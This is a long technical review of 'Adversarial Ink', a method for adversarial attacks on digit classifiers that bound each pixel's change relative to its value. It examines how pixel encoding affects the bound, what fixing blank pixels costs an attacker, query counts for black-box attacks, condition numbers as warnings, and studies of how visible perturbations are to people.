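Shifting the pixel values slightly allows the background to change. LeNet-5 is an early network for reading digits, and *Lenet-5 for MNIST Digit Recognition*, a notebook that rebuilds it, reports that the original work stored background as −0.1 and full ink as 1.175. Zero then corresponds to about 8 per cent ink, so very faint edge pixels stay fixed. Blank paper can change by 0.078ε times the range from blank to full ink.

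The solution is to define the bound on the pixel values themselves and treat the preprocessing as part of the classifier F. This is easy because Beerens and Higham define F as a function on [0,1]ⁿ. Defining the bound this way removes the accidental zeros but still leaves a choice between x and 1 − x.

### Colour

In the usual RGB format, (0, 0, 0) is black and the largest value in all three channels is white (Aware Systems, *TIFF Tag PhotometricInterpretation*). A relative bound on each channel prevents any change to black text but lets white paper take on a tint, because its three channels can fall by different amounts.

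The green and blue channels of a pure red pixel, (1, 0, 0), are zero, so they can't change. The pixel can get darker, but it can't turn orange or pink. If the file stored 1 − x instead, the red channel would be fixed, and the pixel could turn pink but not darken. The bound still allows some changes of colour. With ε = 0.2, a yellow pixel, (1, 1, 0), can become (0.8, 1, 0), which is greener. Croce and Hein avoid most such shifts by using a single multiplier for all three channels of a pixel.

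### Choosing a better tolerance vector

One remedy is to mark the background with a mask first and set fᵢ = 0 there, whatever the stored values are. The mask is defined by position, so inverting the pixel values doesn't affect it. With fᵢ = 1 on the ink, the smallest ε for the four-pixel picture is 0.30 in either encoding. Beerens and Higham suggest using object recognition to find background pixels automatically in complex images, but leave this for future work. However, the result depends on the program that draws the mask, which must class each grey pixel at the edge of a stroke as either ink or background. Moving the boundary between them changes ε.

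Another option is to add a small floor δ to the relative tolerance, fᵢ = |xᵢ| + δ. No pixel is then fixed, so even an all-zero image can have a finite ε. For the four-pixel picture stored as x, the smallest ε is 0.6/(1.3 + 7δ). With δ = 0.05 this is 0.364, and each blank pixel changes by 0.018, or about five of the 255 levels. As δ grows, the bound approaches an ordinary L∞ bound. Arioli and colleagues made a similar compromise in 1988 by raising some of their tolerances for linear equations. With a floor, the background no longer stays perfectly clean, and the encoding problem remains because most of the tolerance still depends on the stored value.

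For dark ink on white paper, stored with black as 0 and white as 1, the direct correction is fᵢ = 1 − xᵢ. This limits changes in proportion to the amount of ink, as f = |x| does for MNIST, and again gives 0.462 for the inverted four-pixel picture. The correction requires knowing that the ink is dark and the paper white. Paper with a brightness of 0.95 is still nearly fixed, but a shaded background of 0.7 can change by up to 0.3ε. If the writing is white on a dark background, the rule keeps the writing nearly fixed and lets the background change.

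Following the general formula, we can set fᵢ = |xᵢ − pᵢ|, where pᵢ is the brightness pixel i would have without any writing. This works for tinted paper and for light writing on dark paper. However, we have to estimate pᵢ from the image, and wherever the estimate is wrong, a perturbation can change blank paper.

### Where the zeros come from

Whether the zeros should stay fixed in an application depends on what produced them and at which stage the attacker can interfere. MNIST's makers, for example, scaled each digit to fit a 20 × 20 box and placed it in a 28 × 28 image, so at least 784 − 400 = 384 pixels in every image are padding added by a program. In the image with 608 zeros, this padding accounts for at least 63 per cent of the zeros.

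An attacker who can only write on the paper can't control the padding, which is as fixed for them as the missing connection between two springs. A stray mark beside the digit would change how the program crops or centres it, but the program would still fill the border with zeros. The other zeros come mostly from real paper, where anyone can make a mark. But because the original scans were bilevel, any haze too faint to count as black would have become pure white. The same conversion would turn slightly faded ink into solid black, undoing much of the uneven inking that the relative bound is supposed to represent.

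An attacker who can edit the finished 28 × 28 file faces none of these restrictions and can change all 608 zeros. The only remaining reason to leave them unchanged is that a person or program may inspect the image and reject it for marks on the background.

A practical test is to find a small perturbation that changes only blank pixels and makes the classifier err, introduce it where the attacker can actually reach, and run the image through the rest of the real process, including any inspection. If the classifier still errs and nobody rejects the image, a measure that keeps zero pixels at zero leaves out a real attack. If scanning removes the marks or the inspection catches them every time, keeping those pixels at zero accurately describes what the attacker can do.

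## How large the perturbations are and how often attacks succeed

An attacker who leaves the blank pixels alone has fewer ways to change the classifier's answer, so usually needs larger changes in the ink. Beerens and Higham measured this increase on MNIST. They present most of the sizes as graphs and print only a few numbers, but theory and experiments from other groups help to check whether those numbers are plausible.

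### The experiments on MNIST

The main network, also used in the earlier comparison with DeepFool, has a single hidden layer and 97 per cent accuracy. Its hidden units use tanh, a smooth S-shaped function, because the attacks need derivatives.

Beerens and Higham chose 30 iterations after tracking the relative 2-norm of the perturbation for one image, and the curves for other images looked similar. Algorithm 1, which computes the Jacobian only once, performed about as well as the first iteration of Algorithm 2, so the later improvement shows the benefit of recomputing the Jacobian. The relative 2-norm sometimes rose under Algorithm 3, which is unsurprising because that algorithm minimises the largest relative change instead.

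The results of the 900 targeted attacks are curves that show the share of attacks that needed at least a given perturbation size. For example, a height of 0.3 at a relative 2-norm of 0.2 would mean that 30 per cent of the attacks needed a perturbation of 0.2 or more and the rest succeeded with less. A lower curve is therefore better for the attacker.

Algorithm 2, the iterative normwise attack, had the lowest curve. Algorithm 3 did "quite poorly". Algorithm 4, which minimises the L2 length but keeps blank pixels fixed, did better than Algorithm 3.

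The choice of measure partly determines this ranking. Algorithm 2 minimises the relative 2-norm and can change any pixel, so it should do best on that measure. Plotting the relative per-pixel ε instead would favour componentwise attacks just as strongly, because ε is infinite for any normwise attack that changes even one blank pixel.

Comparing Algorithms 3 and 4 is more informative, because both keep the background fixed. Algorithm 3 produces longer perturbations because it pushes most inked pixels to the same relative limit. Ordinary L∞ attacks tend to do something similar. *GreedyPixel* (2025), a paper about an attack that changes one pixel at a time, reports that in 1,000 adversarial images from AutoAttack, 70.43 per cent of the perturbation entries under the L∞ limit were exactly plus or minus ε.

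### What counts as a success

Beerens and Higham allow a successful perturbation to have a 2-norm as large as that of the image. This limit is very generous, because even erasing a digit completely, with Δx = −x, gives a relative 2-norm of exactly 1.

They don't state success rates. They say that realistic attacks were very likely to exist for any input, but "realistic" is their own judgement of the images. Even a success rate near 100 per cent would mean little with such a generous limit. A success rate at a small fixed budget would be more useful, and readers can estimate it from the curves for the relative 2-norm.

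Beerens and Higham suggest two reasons for Algorithm 2's slight advantage over DeepFool and PGD in the untargeted test. Algorithm 2 chooses the best output ŷ within the target class, and its iterations improve the linear approximation. The second reason is weak, because DeepFool and PGD also recompute the gradient at each iteration. The final search over multiples doesn't explain the advantage, because all the attacks included it.

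### The cost of leaving the background alone

A conference chapter on the same method gives perturbation sizes for one image, a handwritten 8 that the network reads as a 2 after either attack. The relative 2-norm was 0.09 for DeepFool and 0.23 for the componentwise attack, about 2.6 times as large. The componentwise attack had the same objective as Algorithm 4, so its perturbation was larger because it kept blank pixels fixed, not because of a proportional limit on changes to the inked pixels.

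The two attacks' changes to individual inked pixels differ by more than these two numbers do. The componentwise attack changes only ink, so a typical inked pixel changes by 23 per cent of the ink's typical brightness, where "typical" means the root mean square. If the 8 has 176 inked pixels, like the MNIST image that Martijn Froeling counted, and DeepFool spreads its change evenly over all 784 pixels, then DeepFool changes a typical pixel by only about 4 per cent of the ink's typical brightness.

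Fixing some pixels can never shorten the smallest L2 perturbation, because an attacker who can change any pixel can also use every perturbation that leaves those pixels unchanged. *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* (Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert, 2022) likewise states that, at the same L2 budget, the images an attacker can push across the boundary within a subspace are a subset of those an unrestricted attacker can push across. This applies to the true minimum; in practice, a poor unrestricted attack can still find a longer perturbation than a good restricted one.

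For a linear classifier with two classes, we can calculate the extra cost exactly. The smallest L2 change is m/‖w‖₂ with all pixels free and m/‖w_ink‖₂ with only the ink free, where w_ink contains the weights of the inked pixels. Let s be the ink's share of the squared weights, ‖w_ink‖₂²/‖w‖₂². The cost factor is then

‖w‖₂ / ‖w_ink‖₂ = 1/√s.

In the four-pixel picture, the weights are (−3, −2, 1, −1) and only the last two belong to ink pixels, so s = 2/15 and the factor is 2.74. This matches the increase from 0.155 to 0.424 in the earlier table. For the handwritten 8, a factor of 2.6 would correspond to s ≈ 0.15, but this estimate is rough because the network isn't linear and DeepFool doesn't necessarily find the shortest perturbation.

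If s is zero, no attack on the ink works. Dohmatob and colleagues make the same point about any subspace at right angles to the gradient, since no perturbation within it, however large, brings the image closer to the boundary. This holds only approximately for a curved boundary, because the gradient can change as the perturbation grows.

Attacks that change fewer pixels can also have larger L2 norms when the pixels aren't fixed in advance. *Adversarial Robustness of Bottleneck Injected Deep Neural Networks for Task-Oriented Communication* (2024) compares the fast gradient sign method, which changed nearly all pixels slightly, with the JSMA attack, which changed about 20 per cent of them strongly. JSMA had the larger total L2 norm, but it isn't designed to minimise that norm, so the result only loosely supports the comparison with adversarial ink.

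### Estimating the cost from the number of free pixels

In *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023) tested how much an attack weakens when it can change only some of an image's pixels. For each image, they chose a random subset of pixels and let PGD change only those. They used a small convolutional network on MNIST and two larger networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with many combinations of perturbation budget and subset size.

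With k of n pixels free, the success rate under an L2 budget ε depended almost entirely on the single quantity

ε √(k/n).

An attacker who controls a quarter of the pixels needs about twice the L2 budget to reach the same success rate. Under an L∞ budget ε, the success rate depends on εk/n, where k is the number of pixels the attacker controls and n is the total, so the same attacker needs about four times the budget.

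The linear classifier explains the L2 rule. If only the pixels in a set S can change, the smallest successful change has L2 norm m/√(Σᵢ∈S wᵢ²). When S is a random set of k of the n pixels, the sum averages (k/n)‖w‖₂². Replacing the sum by its average gives √(n/k) × m/‖w‖₂, which is √(n/k) times the unrestricted minimum. Godfrey and colleagues point out that Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard proved the same scaling for the smallest L2 perturbation in 2016, including for some curved boundaries.

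For MNIST, the rule gives the factors below, which are arithmetic estimates, not measurements. The row with 176 pixels uses Froeling's count, and the other rows are hypothetical.

| Inked pixels out of 784 | Share of the image | Estimated L2 cost factor | Estimated L∞ cost factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13% | 2.8 | 7.8 |
| 150 | 19% | 2.3 | 5.2 |
| 176 | 22% | 2.1 | 4.5 |
| 250 | 32% | 1.8 | 3.1 |

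The measured factor of 2.6 for the handwritten 8 would match about 120 inked pixels, or 15 per cent of the image. The number of inked pixels in that 8 is unknown, so the estimate and the measurement agree only roughly.

Dohmatob and colleagues show that when a gradient in n-dimensional space is projected onto a uniformly random k-dimensional subspace, it keeps at least a fraction √(k/n) − t of its length with probability at least 1 − 2e^(−t²n/2). For k = 176, n = 784 and t = 0.1, the fraction is at least 0.37 in at least 96 per cent of cases, so an attack restricted to the subspace needs a perturbation at most 2.7 times as large. They also ran attacks in random subspaces on a network that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 8s, and the success rates stayed above their theoretical lower bounds.

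But the ink in a digit is not a random subset of pixels, because some pixels near the edge are blank in every training image. In a fully connected network, the training data never changes the weights attached to these pixels, because their training gradients are proportional to the pixel values. If these weights stay small, the ink has more than its proportional share of the input gradient, and holding the background fixed weakens the attack less than estimated.

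Blank pixels close to a stroke can have the opposite effect. Extra ink in the gap on the left of a 3 would make it look like an 8, so the classifier may be very sensitive there. In the four-pixel picture, where the blank pixels have the largest weights, the random-pixel rule predicts a factor of √(4/2) = 1.41, about half the true factor of 2.74.

In *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation* (2018), attacks that use only smooth patterns across the image find perturbations close to the best available ones, until the range of allowed patterns becomes too small. Restriction to a well-chosen subspace can therefore weaken an attack much less than restriction to a random subspace of the same size. For adversarial ink, computing s from the gradient for every image would be better than counting inked pixels, and it needs only quantities that the attacks already calculate.

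Holding most pixels fixed doesn't necessarily stop an attack. Dohmatob and colleagues cite an ImageNet attack that succeeded more than 98.6 per cent of the time while changing as few as 1,665 random coordinates out of about 150,000. In ImageNet tests by Godfrey and colleagues with L∞ budgets, success fell substantially only when the attack could change less than about 10 per cent of the entries. Ink covers about twice that share of the image Froeling counted.

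### Which wrong digits are easiest to reach

Keeping the background fixed also changes which mistakes an attacker can cause most easily, as the earlier figures for 3s and 9s showed. In one of the largest shifts in Beerens and Higham's tables, the share of 6s for which 4 was the easiest target rose from 2 per cent under Algorithm 2 to 29 per cent under Algorithm 4.

The most common target changed for only three of the ten digits:

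| Original digit | Most common target, Algorithm 2 | Most common target, Algorithm 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 (42%) | 2 and 8 (19% each) |
| 7 | 2 (40%) | 3 (38%) |
| 9 | 7 (42%) | 4 (63%) |

Beerens and Higham note that no digit is clearly the most common misclassification of 1s under Algorithm 4. They explain that removing ink from a 1 doesn't make it resemble another digit. Algorithm 2, however, can draw the missing parts of a 3 or a 7 on the background.

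These shifts could come from the fixed background or from the quantity that each attack minimises, and the tables for all four algorithms help to separate the two causes. If two algorithms attacked the same images, the differences between their percentages give the minimum share of images whose easiest target changed. Averaged over the ten digits, this minimum is 27 per cent between Algorithms 2 and 4, 8 per cent between Algorithms 3 and 4, and 4 per cent between Algorithms 1 and 2. Most of the shift therefore comes from fixing the blank pixels. Requiring changes to be proportional to brightness makes the perturbations longer but has much less effect on which target is easiest.

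The choice of measure matters to anyone who uses attacks to find out which digits a system might confuse. In a normwise test, a 9 would seem most at risk of becoming a 7, but an attacker who can only alter the ink would usually find it easier to turn it into a 4.

### Other networks

Beerens and Higham repeated the untargeted attacks on two other networks, using 100 images for each. One has the same layers as the original but uses ReLU instead of tanh, and is also 97 per cent accurate. Switching to ReLU made little difference to the results of Algorithm 2 or Algorithm 4.

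The other is a convolutional network, which applies small filters across the whole image. It has two convolutional layers, with 16 and 32 filters of 5 × 5 pixels, and is 99 per cent accurate. Algorithm 2 needed larger perturbations for this network than for the other two. Algorithm 4 needed them only for the images that were hardest to attack, and most images were as vulnerable as before.

The convolutional network was therefore more robust by the normwise measure but hardly more robust against changes to the ink. The gap between the two attacks must also have narrowed for many images, possibly because the convolutional network's gradient is more concentrated on the ink. That would make s larger and reduce the extra perturbation needed when the background is held fixed. This explanation could be checked directly, but one trained network and 100 images are not enough to attribute the difference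 to convolution. With 100 images, a success rate near 50 per cent has a standard error of 5 percentage points.

### Attacks without access to the network

The algorithms need the Jacobian, and computing it normally requires access to the network's internals. Beerens and Higham also tried a black-box version, which estimates the Jacobian from inputs and outputs alone. It raises one pixel by h = 0.001, divides the change in each output by h to estimate one column of the Jacobian, and repeats this for every pixel. On the original and convolutional networks, the results were practically the same as with the exact Jacobian.

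This is expected, because a small step estimates a derivative well when the outputs are accurate. The test doesn't show that the attack would work on a real service, which might return only a label. A label usually stays the same when one pixel changes by 0.001, so the estimated Jacobian would be zero. If the service returns precise probabilities, their logarithms give the network's outputs apart from a shared constant, which is enough for the attack.

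An ordinary greyscale image file has 256 brightness levels, so the smallest possible change on a scale from 0 to 1 is 1/255, or about 0.004. A step of 0.001 would be rounded away when the file is saved. An attacker would have to submit unrounded values or use a larger, less accurate step.

The number of queries is also large. Each Jacobian for an MNIST image requires 785 queries, one for the unchanged image and one for each pixel. Thirty iterations therefore require 23,550 queries for one target class, not counting the final search over multiples. Trying all nine targets takes over 200,000.

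A componentwise attack could eliminate more than three-quarters of the queries, although Beerens and Higham don't discuss this. Algorithms 3 and 4 don't use the Jacobian's columns for blank pixels, so an attacker doesn't need to estimate them. With 176 inked pixels, each iteration needs only 177 queries, and 30 iterations need 5,310. However, leaving the background unchanged requires a larger perturbation.

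### Condition numbers as a warning

Running an attack on every image takes time, so a quick calculation that identifies vulnerable images would be useful. Beerens and Higham tested whether condition numbers could do this. For small changes, the output changes by about AΔx, and

‖AΔx‖₂ ≤ ‖A‖₂ ‖Δx‖₂,

where ‖A‖₂ is the largest factor by which the matrix A can lengthen a vector. Dividing by ‖F(x)‖₂ and writing ε for the relative 2-norm ‖Δx‖₂/‖x‖₂ shows that the relative change in the output is at most about μ₂ε, with

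μ₂ = ‖A‖₂ ‖x‖₂ / ‖F(x)‖₂.

The componentwise counterpart is the earlier μ∞ = ‖ |A|f ‖∞ / ‖F(x)‖∞. *Numerical stability analysis of large language models* (2025) includes this formula, with f = |x|, as one of its condition numbers, but uses it to study numerical stability rather than attacks.

If condition numbers are a good warning, images with a large μ should need only small perturbations. For 1,000 correctly classified images, Beerens and Higham found these correlations:

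| Condition number | Attack | Measure of attack size | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| μ₂ | Algorithm 2 | Relative 2-norm | −0.52 |
| μ∞ | Algorithm 3 | Largest relative change | −0.33 |
| μ∞ | Algorithm 4 | Relative 2-norm | −0.34 |

All three correlations have the expected sign, but the componentwise ones are weaker. Beerens and Higham suggest this may be because componentwise perturbations are larger and the linear approximation is less accurate for them. They conclude only that μ∞ has some relevance as a warning.

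The usual correlation coefficient may make the relationship look weaker than it is, because it measures how well a straight line fits. For the linear classifier with two classes, the smallest relative ε is exactly 1/μ∞, which is a curve. If μ took the values 1 to 5 and every ε were exactly 1/μ, the coefficient would be −0.90. For the values 1 to 100, it would be only −0.48, even though μ would still predict ε perfectly. Comparing ranks or logarithms would be fairer.

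The condition numbers also don't account for the gap between the outputs for the original class and its nearest competitor. For the earlier two-pixel classifier with outputs (p, 2q), at the image (0.8, 0.1), μ₂ is about 1.96 and the smallest attack has a relative 2-norm of 0.33. Adding 10 to both outputs doesn't change any label, derivative or attack, but it reduces μ₂ to 0.11. Within one trained network, the added constant is the same for every image, but the overall size of the outputs can still differ between images with the same gap.

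A more direct predictor is the margin m over the target class divided by the length of its gradient g, which gives the L2 distance exactly for a linear classifier. Dohmatob and colleagues use this ratio in their bounds on success rates. For relative changes, the corresponding quantity is m/(|g|·|x|). Both need only the outputs and the Jacobian, so they take about as much computation as μ₂ and μ∞. Beerens and Higham don't compare them with the condition numbers, so it remains unclear how much of the weak correlation comes from curvature and how much from ignoring the margin.

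In *Lipschitz Constant Meets Condition Number*, Feng, Lin and colleagues (2025) study the condition number of a network's weight matrices. This is the ratio of a matrix's largest singular value to its smallest. They find that heavy pruning, which removes most of the weights, tends to increase this ratio and reduce robustness. The condition number is the same for every image, so unlike μ₂ and μ∞ it can't show which images are easiest to attack.

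### Missing comparisons

None of the three networks in *Adversarial Ink* had adversarial training, and such training could change the results considerably. In the 2022 tests of the SQUAT attack, L2 adversarial training roughly doubled the median length of the perturbations. Nobody appears to have measured whether it protects the ink as much as the background. One could also train against attacks that change only the ink, much as Zhang and colleagues gave important and unimportant pixels different budgets.

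There are also no results for natural photographs. Few pixels in an ordinary photograph are exactly zero, so a zero mask would have little effect. If these pixels contributed 1 per cent of the squared gradient norm, holding them constant would increase the smallest L2 perturbation by about 0.5 per cent in the linear approximation. A relative bound could still matter in dark areas, where it allows only very small changes.

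Beerens and Higham list other datasets and classifiers as future work, but no publication from 2025 or 2026 seems to test the relative per-pixel bound. Recent work on restricted attacks often limits how many pixels can change instead. *FocusBranch* (2026), for example, verifies whether a classifier withstands such changes, without requiring them to be proportional to the original pixel values.

A better experiment would run the same optimiser on the same images under four rules about which pixels can change: all pixels, only inked pixels, only inked pixels with a cap on relative changes, and an equally large random set of pixels. It would include ordinary and adversarially trained networks, and report success rates at several fixed limits on the relative 2-norm, such as 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2. Comparing the uncapped ink attack with the random-pixel attack would show whether changing inked pixels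 is more or less effective than changing the same number of random ones. Comparing the two ink attacks would show how much the cap affects success beyond the restriction to inked pixels.

Suppose an adversarially trained network almost always resists the ink attacks at a budget of 0.1 but often fails when attacks can change any pixel. It would then appear vulnerable in a normwise test but robust in a componentwise one. If both kinds of attack succeeded about equally often at every budget and on every network, the simpler normwise test would be enough to measure robustness.

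## Whether relative changes are harder to see

Beerens and Higham claim in their abstract that changing only the ink makes the altered images "look natural to the naked eye". This is their own judgment, made knowing which images they had altered and how, and they report no study with other observers. Readers can judge for themselves from the supplement, which shows the first training image of each digit after attacks by Algorithms 2, 3 and 4 targeting each of the nine wrong classes, or 90 attacked images per algorithm.

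Their inspection also favoured Algorithm 4, which has no proportional limit, over Algorithm 3, so it is stronger evidence for a clean background than for relative changes.

### Weber's law and stored brightness

One argument for relative limits comes from vision research. Under Weber's law, the smallest change in intensity that people can detect is a constant fraction of the original intensity, so a lamp that is twice as bright has to change by twice as much before anyone notices. *GreedyFool* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) also gives the logarithmic form that Gustav Fechner derived from this law, S = k ln I + C, where I is the physical intensity and S the perceived one. If pixel values were proportional to light intensity and the law held exactly, the largest changes allowed by the bound |Δxᵢ| ≤ ε|xᵢ| would be equally noticeable in bright and dim areas.

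But pixel values usually aren't proportional to light, because most image files use gamma encoding. The light from the screen is roughly the stored value raised to the power 2.2, so a stored value of 0.5 gives about 22 per cent of full light. This encoding makes equal steps in the stored value look roughly equal. Going from 0.2 to 0.3 adds 4 per cent of full light, and going from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 18 per cent. But on the standard CIE scale of perceived lightness, which runs from 0 to 100, the two steps are 12 and 9 points.

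Weber's law fails in the dark parts of an image. Viewers adapt to the overall brightness of the screen, and stray light reflects off the glass, so a very dark pixel has to change by a much larger fraction before the change is visible. A relative bound on stored values is therefore too strict in dark areas compared with bright ones. Gamma encoding does not cause this mismatch. If Weber's law held exactly for light, it would also hold for stored values, because a 10 per cent rise in the stored value always gives about 23 per cent more light.

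The argument is even weaker for MNIST. Its grey values come from smoothing black-and-white scans, so they are not measurements of light, and their appearance depends on how a screen displays them.

### The just-noticeable difference

Engineers who compress images want to know how far a pixel can change before anyone sees it. They call this threshold the just-noticeable difference, or JND. Liu and colleagues use a common formula for it, where I is a brightness level from 0 to 255:

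JND(I) = 17 (1 − √(I/127)) + 3 for I ≤ 127,

JND(I) = (3/128)(I − 127) + 3 for I > 127.

At I = 0 the threshold is 17 + 3 = 20 levels. It falls to 3 at level 127, then rises to 6 at level 255.

The second line simplifies to (3/128)(I + 1), so above mid-grey the formula is almost exactly a relative bound with ε = 0.023. Below mid-grey, the threshold rises as the pixel gets darker, while a relative bound shrinks towards zero. The table compares the formula with a relative bound of ε = 0.1. In the last column, the bound applies to the amount of ink, and the digit is reversed on screen to show dark ink on white paper.

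| Level on screen | JND threshold | Relative bound, shown as stored | Relative bound, shown in reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (black) | 20 | 0 | 25.5 |
| 64 | 7.9 | 6.4 | 19.1 |
| 127 | 3 | 12.7 | 12.8 |
| 191 | 4.5 | 19.1 | 6.4 |
| 255 (white) | 6 | 25.5 | 0 |

For an image shown as stored, the relative bound allows no change to black, where the formula allows the most. For dark ink on white paper, both allow black to change more than white, but the relative bound allows mid-grey to change half as much as black, while the formula allows mid-grey to change less than any other shade.

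In the earlier example of the handwritten 8, the componentwise attack changed a typical inked pixel by 23 per cent of the ink's typical brightness. If that brightness is 0.8, the change is 47 levels, more than twice the highest threshold in the formula, so on this estimate people would notice it.

If DeepFool's change to the same 8 were spread evenly over the image, each pixel would change by about 9 levels. That is above the threshold of 6 for white paper but well below the threshold of 20 for a black background. Beerens and Higham display the digits in black on white because they consider this more realistic, which may have made DeepFool's smears easier to see. The difference between the two displays would be smaller beside the strokes, because Liu and colleagues take I to be the brightest pixel in a 3 × 3 window. A black pixel next to a white one therefore gets a threshold of 6 instead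 of 20.

These estimates are rough because the luminance thresholds come from experiments on uniform backgrounds, as Wang, Feng and colleagues (2020) explain in *Perception Improvement for Free*, and an enlarged 28 × 28 digit is not a uniform image.

### Flat areas and texture

People see a change more easily on a smooth surface than on a busy one, an effect called texture masking. Liu and colleagues illustrate it by changing a 3 × 3 block in a photograph by 100 levels. The block is obvious in a smooth region but hard to find in a textured one.

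Fernandez, Douze and colleagues (2022), in *Active Image Indexing*, cite texture masking as a reason why a uniform L∞ limit doesn't suit human vision. They make small changes to photographs so that a search engine can find copies more reliably, and they limit the change at each pixel to three times an estimated just-noticeable difference (JND). This is a componentwise bound whose tolerance vector is the map of JND estimates. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) describes the contrast part of such a map, in which a pixel can hide a larger change when the gradient around it is stronger.

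Texture masking is the best argument from vision science for leaving a blank background alone, and it doesn't depend on how the file stores blank paper. A background of all 0s is just as flat as a background of all 1s. Wang and colleagues combine a texture term T and a luminance term L into the threshold

JND = T + L − 0.3 min(T, L).

On blank paper T is zero, which leaves only L.

But the middle of a thick pen stroke is also flat, so by the same reasoning, changes should be easy to see in much of the ink that the relative bound allows to vary most. Changes should be hardest to see where the image is busy, but researchers disagree about whether the edge of a stroke counts as busy. Liu and colleagues measure texture by the standard deviation of the 3 × 3 window, which is large on a straight vertical edge, while the σ-map of Croce and Hein allows no changes there.

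### Attacks built on visibility thresholds

In *AdvJND*, Zhang, Qiao and colleagues (2020) modify two L∞ attacks, the one-step fast gradient sign method and its iterated version. They compute a JND value for every pixel from its brightness and texture, square it, and rescale the results so that the largest equals the original limit ε. They then divide any change smaller than ε/2 by four. For example, a pixel with half the maximum JND value changes by ε/16.

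The next table gives their success rates at ε = 0.2, calculated as 100 per cent minus the classifier's accuracy. The rates therefore include images that the classifier got wrong even without an attack, from 2 per cent on MiniImageNet to 17 per cent on CIFAR-10.

| Attack | FashionMNIST | CIFAR-10 | MiniImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step, uniform limit | 87.1% | 91.0% | 56.4% |
| One step, JND weights | 70.5% | 90.8% | 41.5% |
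| Iterated, uniform limit | 94.3% | 92.5% | 98.7% |
| Iterated, JND weights | 83.4% | 92.5% | 97.6% |

The iterated attack loses almost nothing on photographs but 11 percentage points on FashionMNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothes. Zhang and colleagues attribute the loss to the pictures' simple textures and smooth backgrounds, which make changes hard to hide. Changes are also hard to hide in images of handwritten digits.

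They show example pictures but report no image-quality scores or tests with observers. They judged that the iterated attack with JND weights at ε = 0.2 looks about as good as the ordinary one at ε = 0.01. They also found the weighted attack's images at ε = 0.08 similar to DeepFool's, with success rates of 97.5 and 96.4 per cent respectively. DeepFool minimises an ordinary L2 norm, so on photographs a perceptual weighting may have little visible advantage over a normwise attack that keeps its changes as small as possible.

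Wang and colleagues compared image quality more fairly by first matching the attacks' success rates. They attacked 1,000 ImageNet photographs using one network and tested the altered images on six others. The uniform attacks could change every value by up to 14 levels. The spatial version let each pixel change by up to a fixed multiple of its JND, between 2.2 and 2.35. Another version bounded changes in the image's frequency components rather than in individual pixels. Ten volunteers saw each altered photograph beside the original for two seconds and scored it from 1 (very disturbing) to 5 (almost imperceptible distortion).

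| Base attack | Success: uniform / spatial JND / frequency JND | Mean score: uniform / spatial JND / frequency JND |
|---|---|---|
| One-step sign method | 27.8% / 27.8% / 29.8% | 1.79 / 2.88 / 3.79 |
| With momentum | 38.6% / 38.8% / 39.5% | 2.12 / 3.17 / 3.80 |
| With varied inputs | 49.5% / 50.3% / 50.5% | 2.15 / 3.15 / 3.58 |

The spatial version gained about one point each time at nearly the same success rate, and it also scored better on three automatic quality measures. One of these, FSIMc, which runs from 0 to 1, rose from 0.762 to 0.814 for the one-step attack. When Wang and colleagues matched the attacks on FSIMc instead, the spatial version raised the success rate by 1.9 to 4.5 percentage points and the frequency version raised it by 10.1 to 13.1.

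This is good evidence that unequal tolerances can hide changes better than equal ones, at least for photographs and a small panel of viewers. It isn't evidence for tolerances proportional to brightness, because the JND bound also uses texture and allows larger changes to black pixels than to grey ones. A score of about 3 means "fair", so viewers can see the distortion but accept it.

The attack in *GreedyFool* divides the perceived size of each change by the local standard deviation and weights the colour channels, green most and blue least. It searches 12,000 candidate changes and adds the most effective ones until the label changes. It succeeded on all 1,000 test images, but it has no limit on the total change, so the success rate alone is not very informative. In one example it changed a single pixel by 210 levels.

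On one photograph, GreedyFool scored 49.8 on its own visibility measure, compared with 365.9 for the fast gradient sign method. That comparison favours GreedyFool because it is designed to minimise this measure. In a more useful test, sixty people scored the difference between original and altered CIFAR-10 images from 0 to 10, and GreedyFool had the lowest average in all ten classes. However, the other two attacks in the test also changed individual pixels, so it didn't compare GreedyFool with an ordinary L2 or L∞ attack.

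### Do norms predict what people notice?

In an early behavioural study, Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) found that people may classify two altered images differently even when both are equally far from the original in the L0, L2 or L∞ norm. In *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019) object that the study used tiny MNIST and CIFAR-10 images, and that people can notice a change long before it alters what they think the picture shows.

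Sen and colleagues therefore measured directly when people notice a change. They recruited 68 people online and kept the 42 who passed all the attention checks. Each participant saw photographs of a panda, a macaw and a cat, and pressed an arrow key to increase a change until it was just noticeable. Each photograph had ten kinds of change, including two from adversarial attacks.

One comparison is evidence against every p-norm as a measure of how visible a change is. Participants changed the red values of 288 pixels in the cat photograph, either scattered at random or around the eyes. Changing the same number of values by the same step gives the same size in any p-norm, so if a p-norm measured visibility, people should have noticed both changes at the same step. The median threshold was 62 levels for the scattered pixels and 37 for those around the eyes.

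In the panda photograph, participants noticed a loss of contrast in a central square at a median of 6 levels, but over the whole picture only at 9.5. Every p-norm predicts the opposite, because changing the whole picture affects nearly nine times as many values. Sen and colleagues suspect that the edges of the square made the change easier to notice. If the same is true of handwriting, a stroke that fades evenly should be less noticeable than one with the grey patches beside full-strength ink that Algorithm 3 tends to produce.

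Of the measures tested, the 3-norm came closest to a constant value at the point where people noticed a change, though it still varied a lot. None of the measures tested was a relative per-pixel measure.

Other studies find that norms don't fully match human perception. Salamati, Soudjani and Majumdar (2019), in *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples*, asked 20 people to pick the five altered images closest to an original, and the resulting ranking differed from the L1 ranking. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, asked people whether pairs of images were the same or different, using seven attacks at three strengths each. The participants' answers correlated strongly (r = 0.94) with LPIPS, a distance between the activations that two images produce in a neural network. Even with an untrained network, LPIPS tracked the answers better than L2 did.

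This seems to conflict with Sen and colleagues, who found that distances inside a network fit human judgement badly. But they used only the last hidden layer of one network and tested whether the distance was the same at every threshold, a harder test than correlation.

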